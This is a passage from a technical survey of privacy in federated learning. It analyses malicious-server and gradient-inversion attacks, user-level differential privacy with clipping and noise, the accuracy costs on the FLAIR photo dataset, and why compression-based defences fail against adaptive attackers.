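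The size of the cohort makes no difference, and one round is enough. The method also works with FedAvg, since the other phones return the altered model unchanged and the server can subtract those copies from the sum. Once the server has isolated the target's update, it can use any of the attacks that need a single update. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) recovered more than half the ImageNet images in batches of 100 by changing a model's weights. They suggest sending their altered model to the target in this way. Diana and colleagues likewise assume in *No More Guessing* that phones train whatever parameters they receive without checking them.

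Phones that are not under attack can easily detect the crude version of the attack because their updates are zero, but the target receives an ordinary model and can't. If phones dropped out whenever their update was zero, too few would remain to meet the minimum cohort size, and the server would learn nothing. To avoid this check, a server could send a well-trained model to the other phones and an untrained one to the target, whose larger gradients would then dominate the sum. The server would get a noisier copy of the target's update, and limiting the length of each update would weaken the attack.

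Pasquini and colleagues also devised a version that is harder to detect. It reveals one yes-or-no fact about the target, such as whether a particular image is in the current batch. The server trains the target's model so that two chosen parameters receive a gradient only if the image is present, and it alters the other users' models so that those two parameters never receive one. Any gradient in those two positions of the sum must then come from the target. The two parameters made up about 0.0007% of the network, and ordinary updates contain many zeros, so two more are not reliable evidence of tampering. The test's overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst setting. All the errors were false alarms, often caused by similar-looking images.

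Both versions require the server to send different models to different phones, so phones could detect them by comparing a short fingerprint of the model they received before sending their updates. Phones normally communicate through the server, which could alter the fingerprints, so each phone would have to sign its own. This check would not catch a harmful model that the server sends to everyone. Such a model could still reveal to the server that somebody in the cohort has a certain image, but not who. Boenisch and colleagues describe another attack, by Wen and colleagues, that changes the model's last layer so that one example dominates the sum. It needs many updates from the same user, and it sets so many weights to zero that an inspection would easily reveal it.

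Kerkouche and colleagues consider malicious servers less likely in practice than curious ones, since cryptographic checks can expose tampering and a company caught doing it would lose its reputation. That argument is stronger for a few hospitals that can audit one another than for phone owners, who have no easy way to inspect a model that arrives overnight. On phones, a curious server rarely gets enough sums to separate out individual updates, while a malicious one needs only a single round and can choose any cohort size. *When the Aggregator Cheats* suggests stronger protocols that verify the aggregation, but notes that they still require a lot of resources for language models with billions of parameters. Protected hardware that runs only published programs is an alternative.

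## Clipping, noise and user-level differential privacy

Secure aggregation leaves the exact sum of the cohort's updates and the finished model exposed. Differential privacy limits how much either can depend on any one person. During training, the system caps each user's influence and adds enough random noise to mask the influence that remains.

### The definition, in odds

Song and colleagues use the standard definition for whole users. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them includes all the examples of one additional user. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

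$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

The output is the trained model, or the whole series of models if others can see the intermediate ones. A smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee. The number $\delta$ allows for rare failures and has to be smaller than $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of users. Otherwise a procedure that published all the data of one randomly chosen user would satisfy the definition, with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/N$.

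By Bayes' rule, and ignoring $\delta$, seeing the output can multiply an attacker's odds that a person took part by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, that factor is about 7.4, so an attacker who thought the chance was 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, can end up with odds of at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | A suspicion of 1% can rise to | A suspicion of 50% can rise to |
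|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

These limits hold for any auxiliary data the attacker has and any attack method, including future ones. Later use of the model cannot weaken them unless it involves the private data again.

User-level differential privacy limits only what an attacker learns because of a person's own data. The attacker can still infer things about a person from patterns in the population, even if that person never took part.

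### Clip, sum and add noise

The usual algorithm changes FedAvg in two places. It shortens any update longer than a fixed bound $C$, and it adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the cohort's $n$ updates before averaging:

$$\tilde\Delta_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right), \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n}\tilde\Delta_k + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I).$$

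The noise multiplier $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry divided by the clipping bound. Without clipping, no fixed amount of noise would be enough, because one user could send an arbitrarily large update.

In the text-message example, the phones' updates were +4, +1 and −1. With equal weights and a bound of 2, clipping shrinks phone A's update from +4 to +2, and the sum is 2. Removing A would change the sum to 0, and removing any other phone would change it by less. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, equal to the most any phone can contribute. The average over the three phones is then 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.67, which is nearly useless for training. With 5,000 phones, the same noise would give the average a standard deviation of only 0.0004.

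Clipping also distorts the result. The average of the original updates was 1.33, and clipping halved it because phone A's owner was the unusual one. Lowering the clipping bound reduces the noise required but distorts more updates. For FLAIR, Song and colleagues adjusted the bound during training to match the 10th percentile of update lengths, so about nine in ten updates were shortened.

Ngo and colleagues found that in secure aggregation, the gap between two possible contributions can grow with the number of parameters. Deliberately adding noise fixes this weakness. Two clipped updates are at most $2C$ apart, so noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every direction limits the gap to $2/\sigma$ standard deviations, regardless of model size. With $\sigma = 5$, an attacker who knows both candidate updates exactly and sees one noisy sum still guesses wrong at least 42% of the time.

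Each round releases another noisy average, so the privacy loss accumulates. A privacy accountant, which adds up this loss, calculates the noise needed for a given $\varepsilon$ over all of training. The amount depends on how often each user takes part. Song et al. and Granqvist et al. both assume that each user joins a round independently at random and that the attacker does not know who joined. This uncertainty reduces the noise required. But a server that handles the connections usually knows who joined, so an $\varepsilon$ calculated this way is a better measure of protection against people who receive the model than of protection against the server.

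### Why the unit must be a person

Some systems guarantee privacy for single examples instead of whole users. In the definition, $D$ and $D'$ then differ by one photograph. Suppose each image has pure differential privacy, meaning $\delta = 0$, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Removing one image changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. Removing a user's 50 images one after another can apply that factor 50 times:

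$$\left(e^{0.1}\right)^{50} = e^{5} \approx 148 .$$

The budget for the user is therefore 5, and a 1% suspicion that the user took part could rise to 60%. For a FLAIR user at the limit of 512 photographs, the budget would be about 51, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. A nonzero $\delta$ also grows, by a factor of about 1,400 over the same 50 steps, so a $\delta$ of 0.00001 becomes 0.014.

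These figures are upper limits, and the true loss may be smaller if a user's photographs have little in common. Usually they do have something in common, and noise that hides the effect of one photograph among 50 can leave the user's offset visible, because all 50 contribute to it. Example-level privacy is therefore least suited to stopping attacks that identify people or infer their traits, because those attacks rely on this offset.

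The two guarantees are easy to confuse because a paper offering either one may report "ε = 2". *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) includes a table of more than 70 papers on differentially private federated learning, which lists the unit of protection separately from the privacy budget. Many of the experiments that protect single samples have only 10 to 100 clients. The budgets in the table range from 0.01 to 1,000 and can't be compared without checking the unit of protection.

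Client-level differential privacy is equivalent to user-level differential privacy only if each person has one client. Someone who takes part with both a phone and a tablet counts as two clients, so under pure differential privacy the bound on their privacy loss, ε, doubles.

### Where the noise is added

The server can add the noise after it receives the updates. This is the simplest arrangement, but the noise protects only what the server releases afterwards. The server's operator can still use any attack that works on a single update before the noise is added. A company can therefore truthfully report a small $\varepsilon$ for its model while its server holds unprotected updates.

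Alternatively, each phone can use local differential privacy, adding enough noise to protect its own update before sending it. This requires no trust in the server. But because every phone adds the full amount of noise, the noise in a sum of $n$ updates has a standard deviation of $\sigma C\sqrt n$ instead of $\sigma C$. With 5,000 phones, that is about 71 times as large.

Secure aggregation allows a compromise called distributed differential privacy. Each of the $n$ phones adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C/\sqrt n$ and then masks its update. The server sees only the sum, in which the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$. The table compares the arrangements for 5,000 phones with $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$.

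| Where the noise is added | Noise from each phone | Noise in the average | What protects an update from the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the phone, without masking | 1 | 0.014 | The phone's own noise |
| On the phone, before masking | 0.014 | 0.0002 | The masks and everyone's noise together |
| At an ordinary server | None | 0.0002 | Nothing |
| Inside protected server hardware | None | 0.0002 | The hardware |

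If a fifth of the phones drop out before sending anything, the total noise in the distributed version falls to about 89% of the planned level. Phones can add slightly more noise to allow for this. The noise must also take whole-number values, because masking works on whole numbers. Several of the methods in Wei and colleagues' table use such noise.

Distributed noise also limits the damage from the model-inconsistency attack by Pasquini and colleagues, in which the server makes every phone except the target send an update of zero. Honest phones still add their share of noise to those zeros, so the server receives the target's clipped update plus the full noise. But if the server has filled the cohort with fake phones, they can omit their shares, which leaves less noise on the target's update.

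Wei and colleagues propose a related system with several servers. Each client adds noise to its gradient, splits the result into random pieces that add up to it, and sends one piece to each intermediate server. Each intermediate server adds up the pieces it receives and sends only the total to the main server, which uses these totals to reconstruct the noisy sum of the gradients. A single dishonest intermediate server learns nothing about an individual gradient, and reconstructing a client's noisy gradient would take the pieces from all the intermediate servers.

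In Google's newest system, described by Daly and colleagues, programs inside protected hardware compute the updates and add the noise. This gives the same accuracy as server-side noise, and the operator sees only the noisy results as long as the hardware is secure. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has limitations.

Restarting a failed program in such a system could weaken privacy. If an operator could run the same round repeatedly with fresh noise each time, averaging the results of 100 runs would reduce the noise to a tenth of its original level. The hardware therefore prevents the program from resuming from a point before the last released result.

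### The cost on FLAIR

Song and colleagues measured how much user-level differential privacy reduces accuracy on real people's photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 network with 11 million parameters to recognise the 17 coarse labels, with $\varepsilon = 2$ for 5,000 rounds. Their main measure is per-class average precision, which scores how well the model ranks photographs for each label and weights all labels equally.

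For a model pretrained on public images, the score fell from 62.1 to 44.3 when they added privacy. For a model trained from scratch, it fell from 50.4 to 28.8. The overall score, in which common labels count for more, fell much less for the pretrained model, from 88.8 to 80.2. The difference comes from the rare labels:

| Label, from common to rare | Without privacy | With ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 91.2 | 84.1 |
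| Food | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| Animal | 90.2 | 76.8 |
| Celebration | 35.0 | 3.9 |
| Fire | 61.1 | 18.6 |
| Games | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Religion | 7.6 | 0.7 |

In a cohort of 5,000 users, about 4,350 would typically have a photograph labelled "structure" and only 70 would have one labelled "religion", but the noise is the same for both labels. Clipping prevents those 70 from compensating with larger updates. A better algorithm can reduce this problem but can't remove it, because a model that learned a subject from only one or two people would reveal that they took part. The model therefore works worst for people with unusual photographs, who also gain the most from the protection.

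With the 1,628 fine labels, the pretrained model scored 2.0 without differential privacy and 0.5 with it. The same model scored 20.3 when trained on all the photographs in one place, so most of the drop in score came from federated training.

The researchers simulated the cohort of 5,000. They trained on 200 users per round and reduced the noise to one twenty-fifth, so that the average had the same added noise as an average over 5,000. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but the model they trained does not have the stated privacy guarantee. The smaller cohort also has more sampling variation, which probably makes the results slightly worse than those from a real cohort of 5,000.

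*On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues, 2023) later kept most of the pretrained network fixed and trained only its last layer and small adapters that scale and shift the signals inside it. This raised ResNet-18's score with differential privacy to 51.9 and cut the number of values each phone sends from 11.2 million to 17,000. A larger network, pretrained on more images, scored 59 with differential privacy and 74.7 without it.

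Granqvist and colleagues, who include two of the three FLAIR researchers, later reported a score of 61.5 with server-side noise at $\varepsilon = 2$. Their scores without privacy were between 61.1 and 61.8, so adding privacy no longer noticeably lowered the score. But their privacy calculation assumed a population of a million users, and FLAIR has only 41,131 training users.

| Study | Network | Users assumed | Without privacy | With ε = 2 |
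|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 41,131 | 62.1 | 44.3 |
| Tobaben and colleagues | Vision transformer | 41,131 | 74.7 | 59 |
| Granqvist and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1,000,000 | 61.1 to 61.8 | 61.5 |

With 5,000 users per round for 5,000 rounds, each of 41,131 users would take part about 608 times, while each of a million would take part about 25 times and could be hidden with far less noise. Granqvist and colleagues argue that assuming a million users is fair for companies with millions of devices. Their result is therefore a forecast for a large deployment and doesn't show that 41,131 people could get the same accuracy with the same protection.

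### Why numbers help

The noise in the average is $\sigma C/n$, so a larger cohort reduces it. At a fixed $\sigma$, increasing the cohort from 200 users to 5,000 divides the noise by 25, while the useful part of the average stays about the same size. Song and colleagues found that larger cohorts made private training faster and more accurate.

The benefit has a limit, because a larger cohort also selects each user more often. If $N$ is the population and $T$ the number of rounds, the noise multiplier needed at high noise levels is roughly

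$$\sigma \approx c\,\frac{n}{N}\,\frac{\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\sigma C}{n} \approx c\,C\,\frac{\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{N\,\varepsilon},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The cohort size $n$ cancels. Once the cohort is a substantial share of the population, enlarging it further barely reduces the noise, and only a larger population, fewer rounds or a weaker guarantee will. By this formula, a million users need up to 24 times less noise in the average than 41,131 users. The approximation is too optimistic at low noise levels, so the real reduction is somewhat smaller.

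Small populations can make private training fail. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (2025) gave three groups of clients different privacy budgets by selecting some groups more often. With budgets of 1, 2 and 3, its models for CIFAR-10 and for photographs of house numbers did no better than random guessing. Even with budgets of 10, 20 and 30, accuracy dropped noticeably.

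Daly and colleagues show how scheduling can reduce the noise without changing the cohort size. In Google's older system, phones joined whenever they were available. For an English keyboard model with cohorts of 6,500, one phone could take part up to eight times in 5,000 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds between two contributions. The new system first collected 11.8 million encrypted uploads, then cycled through them. One cycle took about 1,800 rounds, so no phone's data appeared more than three times. For the same privacy budget, the noise multiplier fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

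The operator can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so this system does not rely on keeping the cohort secret. Instead, it uses noise correlated between rounds, which lets some of the noise from one round cancel in later ones. Granqvist and colleagues tested a method of this kind on Stack Overflow posts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word, fell from 69.1 with ordinary Gaussian noise to 62.5. On FLAIR, the method made hardly any difference.

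Daly and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed total number of contributions, larger cohorts and fewer rounds improve the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio drops suddenly whenever the plan requires one more contribution from each phone, so they recommend stopping just before that point. A very large cohort also wastes data, since each additional user improves a training step less than the previous user did.

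### The motion-sensor study

Akarma and colleagues tested clipping and noise against an attack that identifies clients. They intended the work for connected cars but used a public dataset of 10,299 smartphone motion records from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking. They pooled the records and divided them among ten artificial clients with different mixes of activities. Because a client in this study is not a person, the results show how well an attacker can recognise a mix of activities rather than somebody's gait.

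The clients trained a small network for 20 rounds, with five passes over their data per round. Each client clipped its update to a length of 1, added Gaussian noise and sent the result to the server without secure aggregation. The server recorded who sent each update in the first eight rounds, used these records to train several classifiers, and then tried to identify the senders in later rounds. Training the classifiers on clipped, noisy updates makes this a fairer test of the defence than training them on clean ones.

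The attack was almost always right without any defence, but with clipping and noise it did little better than the 10% expected from random guessing. The values in the last column come from the formula in the paper.

| Noise σ | Model accuracy | Clients identified | ε printed in the paper | ε from the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | 94.4% | 12.7% | – | No guarantee |
| 0.05 | 94.2% | 16.4% | over 1,000 | 4,429 |
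| 0.1 | 93.0% | 14.8% | 296 | 1,215 |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 16.4% | 74 | 357 |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 15.8% | 12.1 | 83 |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 14.8% | 31.4 | 31 |

The formula gives the smallest value of $T\alpha/(2\sigma^2) + \ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$ over all $\alpha > 1$, with $T = 20$ rounds and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The minimum can be written directly as

$$\varepsilon = a + 2\sqrt{a\ln(1/\delta)}, \qquad a = \frac{T}{2\sigma^2}.$$

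For $\sigma = 0.1$, $a$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 1,000 + 215 = 1,215, not the printed 296. The printed budgets for 0.2 and 0.5 are also too small. The printed budgets for 0.5 and 1.0 can't both be right, because the budget rises from 12.1 to 31.4 when the noise doubles, and more noise can't weaken the guarantee.

Even the corrected budgets understate the privacy loss for the purpose of the study. The formula compares a client's update with no update, a distance of at most 1 after clipping. An attacker trying to tell two senders apart compares one update with another, and the two can be up to 2 apart. Doubling the distance has the same effect as halving the noise, so the budget at $\sigma = 1.0$ becomes 83 instead of 31.

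With clipping alone, identification fell from almost 100% to 12.7%, but it is doubtful that clipping itself caused the fall. Clipping multiplies a whole update by a single number, which shortens it but leaves its direction unchanged. Akarma and colleagues suggest that it works by removing differences in length between clients, but their attack already removes those differences by rescaling every update to the same length before doing anything else. A clipped update and the original should therefore be identical after rescaling. Clipping does slow training and so changes the later models, but the final model was as accurate as without a defence, and the clients' data were just as different. A more likely reason is a difference in how the two experiments processed the updates. The code is public, so others could check this by running the same classifier on the same updates before and after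 clipping.

The experiment gives no evidence that adding noise to the clipped updates helped. Every row of the table includes clipping, and with noise added, identification stayed at 12.7% or higher except at a noise level of 0.01, where it was 12.0%. The paper recommends that setting as its strongest overall defence, but by its own formula the privacy budget there is about 102,000.

Akarma and colleagues also tried dividing the clients into separate groups, each with its own model and no noise. They report identification rates of 50%, 33% and 20% for groups of two, three and five, the same as random guessing within a group. Their proof that an attacker can do no better assumes that the updates within a group are indistinguishable. That assumption needs separate evidence, since the attack could tell all ten undefended clients apart.

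### Low attack accuracy with a large ε

An attack can fail even when $\varepsilon$ is large, because the attack's accuracy measures what one attacker achieved, while $\varepsilon$ limits what any attacker could achieve. With a budget of 1,215, the limit is too high to rule out any attack, so the only evidence of privacy is that the classifiers the researchers tried failed.

Those classifiers had a difficult task. The network has about 178,000 parameters, so noise of 0.1 in each entry adds up to a random vector about 42 times as long as the longest clipped update. The attack learned from 80 noisy updates, eight per client, after reducing each to 50 numbers by keeping the directions in which the updates varied most. With so much noise, most of these directions would be random.

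An attacker who can predict the updates has a much easier task. Suppose two clients' clean updates both have length 1 and are at right angles, so they are about 1.4 apart. The attacker measures the noisy update only along the line between them. The noise along that line has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two clean updates are 14 standard deviations apart and the attacker almost never confuses the clients. If the predicted line had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to the true one, the gap would still be seven standard deviations, and the attacker would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

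A server could make such predictions using the method of Orekondy and colleagues, who simulated a target's training on auxiliary data. It is unknown how accurate the predictions would be for these clients, and Akarma and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. They describe their results as strong empirical privacy with only loose formal guarantees. The formal guarantees are loose, but the claim of strong empirical privacy needs support from tests with stronger attacks.

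With more noise, the guarantee begins to limit even this attacker. At $\sigma = 1.0$, the two clients are 1.4 standard deviations apart, and an attacker who knows both updates exactly is wrong 24% of the time in one round. Combining all 20 rounds cuts the error rate to about 0.1%, consistent with the still very large privacy budget. The model's accuracy at this noise level had fallen to 38%, so with ten clients no noise level in the study gave both a useful model and a meaningful guarantee.

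Tobaben and colleagues tested a strong membership-inference attack against models trained with a small privacy budget. They fine-tuned image classifiers centrally on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-100. The differential privacy they used protects single pictures rather than users. The attack compares the target model with 256 models trained for the purpose. In one setting without differential privacy, it identified 82% of the training pictures while wrongly accepting only 0.1% of others. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a slightly different choice of trained parameters, it identified 0.3% at the same false-positive rate.

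The definition limits an attack's true positive rate to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate, plus $\delta$. In this test, with $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is about 0.8%. The attack's true positive rate was 0.3%, so a better attack could raise it only to that limit. For the motion-sensor clients at $\sigma = 0.1$, a better attack could raise identification from 15% to nearly 100% without violating the guarantee.

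## Compression, data mixing and other defences without a formal guarantee

Many proposed defences have no ε, so the only evidence for them is that particular attacks failed. Several began as ways to save bandwidth, because phones have to upload millions of numbers over slow connections. Researchers noticed that compressing an update also degraded the images that attackers reconstructed from it.

### What compression keeps

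Pruning keeps the largest entries of an update by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Sign-only training, or signSGD, sends only the sign of each entry. Quantisation rounds each entry to one of a few levels. With seven levels, an entry takes 3 bits instead of the usual 32.

Suppose a phone trains on different photographs in two rounds, sending the update (9, −6, 1, −2, 1, 2) in one and (8, −7, −2, 1, 2, −1) in the other. The first two entries hardly change because they reflect the owner's habits, while the other four depend on details of the individual photographs. The table shows what the phone sends under each method and how similar in direction the two resulting updates are.

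| Method | First update | Second update | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, −6, 1, −2, 1, 2) | (8, −7, −2, 1, 2, −1) | 0.88 |
| Pruning to two entries | (9, −6, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (8, −7, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.99 |
| Quantisation to multiples of 3 | (9, −6, 0, −3, 0, 3) | (9, −6, −3, 0, 3, 0) | 0.87 |
| Signs only | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 |

Pruning deletes the four entries that an attacker would need to reconstruct the photographs, but it makes the two updates more alike because it removes mostly noise and keeps the user's offset. Real updates do not separate this neatly into noise and offset, since an offset also has many small entries and one unusual photograph can cause a few large ones. Even so, the positions of the remaining entries are a clue to the user's identity.

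Keeping only the signs has the opposite effect in this example, because a small entry then counts as much as a large one. Someone comparing the two signed updates in full would see no resemblance. A classifier trained on many signed updates could still learn that this user's first sign is always plus and the second always minus, and ignore the rest.

### Attackers who know the defence

Li and colleagues, whose attack inferred gender from the gradients of an income model, tested five defences against two kinds of attacker. A static attacker is unaware of the defence and trains on ordinary gradients. An adaptive attacker applies the defence to the auxiliary gradients before training on them.

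The defences included sending only the sign of each gradient entry and pruning 99% of entries. In a third, adversarial perturbation, the client uses public data to train its own classifier to infer gender from gradients. It then alters each gradient in five small steps until that classifier gets the answer wrong, changing no entry by more than 0.005. The fourth, a variational information bottleneck, adds a layer that replaces each example's features with a random draw and is penalised during training for keeping much information about the input. The fifth, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds noise. Its stated ε was 96.9 per step, which is far too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

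The table gives the attacker's advantage, the share of a constant guess's mistakes that the attack avoids.

| Defence | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Pruning | 0 | 0.78 |
| Signs only | 0 | Defence ineffective |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0 | 1.00 |
| Information bottleneck | Attack still works | Attack still works |
| DP-SGD | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Pruning raised the adaptive attacker's error rate only from about 2% to about 7%. Against a static attacker, signs had looked like the best defence because they cut the attacker's advantage to zero without reducing the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested the defences against their other attacks, including re-identification, and concluded that most offer only security through obscurity.

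DP-SGD did well partly because the attack was weak. The attack shortened the gradients by keeping only the largest of every three neighbouring entries, which in a noisy gradient is often the one with the most noise. Li and colleagues then tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the gradients vary most, and kept 50 of those directions.

| ε per step | How the attacker shortened gradients | AUROC | Correct guesses | Advantage |
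|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.9 | Largest of three entries | 0.30 | 57% | 0.00 |
| 96.9 | PCA | 0.98 | 94% | 0.82 |
| 6.46 | PCA | 0.70 | 70% | 0.06 |

With PCA, the attack succeeded against the noise that had seemed to stop it, and it took 15 times as much noise to bring the advantage close to zero. An advantage of zero can also mislead. The AUROC of 0.30 in the first row is as far from chance as 0.70, so an attacker who reversed the ranking would have learned something about gender.

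Noise protects a single field in a single record better than ε suggests. Li and colleagues built artificial records in which changing one field moved the gradient as far as possible, and measured how well an observer could detect the change through the noise. For census records with 14 fields, the measured privacy loss was about 16 to 26 times smaller than the theoretical one. They see this as a reason to accept a large ε when an attacker is guessing only one field. The result doesn't carry over to a trait shared by everything on a phone, because such a trait affects the gradient of every example.

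### Counting the bits that remain

Li and colleagues explain these results through mutual information, which measures how much an observer could learn about the trait $a$ from the defended gradient $\tilde g$:

$$I(a;\tilde g) = H(a) - H(a \mid \tilde g).$$

$H(a)$ is the uncertainty about the trait beforehand, in bits, and $H(a \mid \tilde g)$ is what remains after seeing the gradient. For a gender split of 68 to 32, $H(a)$ is 0.90 bits. A result called Fano's inequality links these quantities to the error rate $e$ of any attack. For a trait with two values, it gives

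$$H(a \mid \tilde g) \le -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

At the 7% error rate after pruning, the right-hand side is 0.36 bits, so the pruned gradients must have carried at least 0.54 of the 0.90 bits, compared with at least 0.76 without a defence. The inequality gives only a lower bound on the information in the gradients, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the information is missing. This is why results against static attackers are weak evidence that a defence works.

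Pruning gradients or sending only their signs reduces the number of bits a phone sends, but neither method specifically removes information about gender. A model with a million parameters still produces a million signs, and gender takes less than one bit. Adversarial perturbation can add information about gender, because the client uses the true gender to work out which way to push the gradient. The push therefore differs between women's and men's data, and an adaptive attacker can learn to recognise it. The information bottleneck limits what the model's internal features retain about the input, but this does not necessarily limit what the gradient reveals about gender.

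Random noise is different because it limits what can pass from the true gradient to the released one, whatever the attacker wants to know. Suppose a phone clips an update with $d$ entries to length $C$ and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry. The standard formula for a noisy channel then gives

$$I(a;\tilde g) \le \frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{d\sigma^2}\right) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2\ln 2} \approx \frac{0.72}{\sigma^2}\ \text{bits}.$$

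With $\sigma = 1$, one update reveals at most 0.72 bits of information about anything. Singling out one person among 10,000 requires 13.3 bits, so it takes at least 19 such updates. But this limit is an average over people, and Li and colleagues warn that mutual information can be low even when a few people are at high risk.

### Images from compressed updates

Compression should protect photographs better than traits, because reconstructing a photograph takes far more information than inferring a trait. Early tests supported this. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared three defences and found that a suitable combination weakened existing attacks, even under assumptions that favoured the attacker. Those attacks had not been designed to counter the defences.

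*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack designed for compressed updates. It searches for versions of the images at a quarter of the original width and height, which cuts the number of unknown values for a 128 × 128 pixel colour image from 49,152 to 3,072. A neural network trained on public photographs then sharpens the result. With both techniques, the search needs about 100 steps instead of 10,000.

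In the main tests, each client trained on 16 ImageNet photographs for five local epochs, and the attacker knew the labels. The reconstructions resembled the originals even after 3-bit quantisation or pruning that removed 95% of entries. When clients sent only the signs of their updates, the attack passed the gradient of each guess through a smooth approximation of the sign function and compared the output with the signs it received. The resulting images had low contrast because signs carry no magnitudes, but the main objects and much of the background were recognisable.

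The number of signs makes it less surprising that they are enough. A batch of 16 small images has about 49,000 unknowns, and a network like ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, provides more than 200 signs for each unknown.

These reconstructions are better than those Guo and colleagues obtained after several local steps, and the test conditions may explain some of the difference. The learning rate was only 0.005, so local training changed the model little, and the networks did not use batch normalisation, a feature that hindered attacks in tests by Valadi and colleagues. The sharpening network was also trained on ImageNet photographs and may have supplied some of the detail. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, conclude that gradient inversion poses only a limited threat to practical systems, but their conclusion concerns attacks on federated learning in general and does not attribute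 the limited threat to compression in particular.

Yue and colleagues also defeated two defences that disturb the model's internal features. One, Soteria, alters the gradient of only one fully connected layer, so an attacker can get around it by ignoring that layer. When noise was added to the clipped gradient instead, the reconstructions degraded gradually as the noise increased. They retained some structure even when the noise had 100 times the power of the gradient, by which point the model's accuracy had dropped severely.

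Other attacks do not use a search. *Learning to Invert* (2022) trains a neural network to turn gradients into images. The attacker makes the training pairs of images and gradients from auxiliary data. To handle gradients that are pruned or reduced to their signs, the attacker applies the same compression to the training gradients, as Li and colleagues did for gender. Guo and colleagues list another generative attack, designed specifically for highly compressed gradients.

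### Defences from 2026

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, November 2026) proposed a defence called NODE. The client adds random noise at right angles to its gradient, scaling the noise so that the result always has the same cosine similarity to the original gradient. At a similarity of 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. Because the noise has no component along the gradient, the update still moves the model in the right direction on average. The noise also shrinks with the gradient as training converges.

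An earlier defence, *CENSOR* (2025), was meant to send an update at right angles to the gradient. Ren and Zhang report a mistake in its formula that left part of the gradient's direction in the update. When they corrected it, training could fail, as one would expect, because to a first approximation a step at right angles to the gradient doesn't reduce the model's error.

The table compares NODE with older defences on CIFAR-10, with three clients, batches of 16 and one local step. It gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between reconstructions and originals, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. CI-Net is a generative attack.

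| Defence | Model accuracy | SSIM, CI-Net | SSIM, best of four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise setting | 85.1% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gradient dropout | 87.8% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| NODE, similarity 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| NODE, similarity 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.08 | 0.16 |

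Pruning was one of the best defences in the table against the other four attacks, but CI-Net still recovered close copies of the images. The results also depend on the data. On chest X-rays, CI-Net scored 0.96 against Soteria, no lower than with no defence.

NODE did well against all five attacks, but Ren and Zhang report no test with an attacker who knows that NODE is in use. Standard attacks search for images whose gradient points in the same direction as the update. With NODE, the gradient of the true images has a similarity of exactly 0.1 to the update, so these attacks optimise for the wrong value. An adaptive attacker could search for a similarity of 0.1 instead. It is unknown whether that would work, because many wrong images might also have that similarity.

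Recognising a person could be much easier. Suppose an attacker simulates the updates of two candidates, and the simulations have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the true gradient. NODE reduces these to about 0.05 and 0.03. In a model with 11 million parameters, the similarity between two unrelated random directions is typically about 0.0003. The gap of 0.02 between the candidates is more than 60 times that, so the noise would hardly affect which candidate the attacker chooses.

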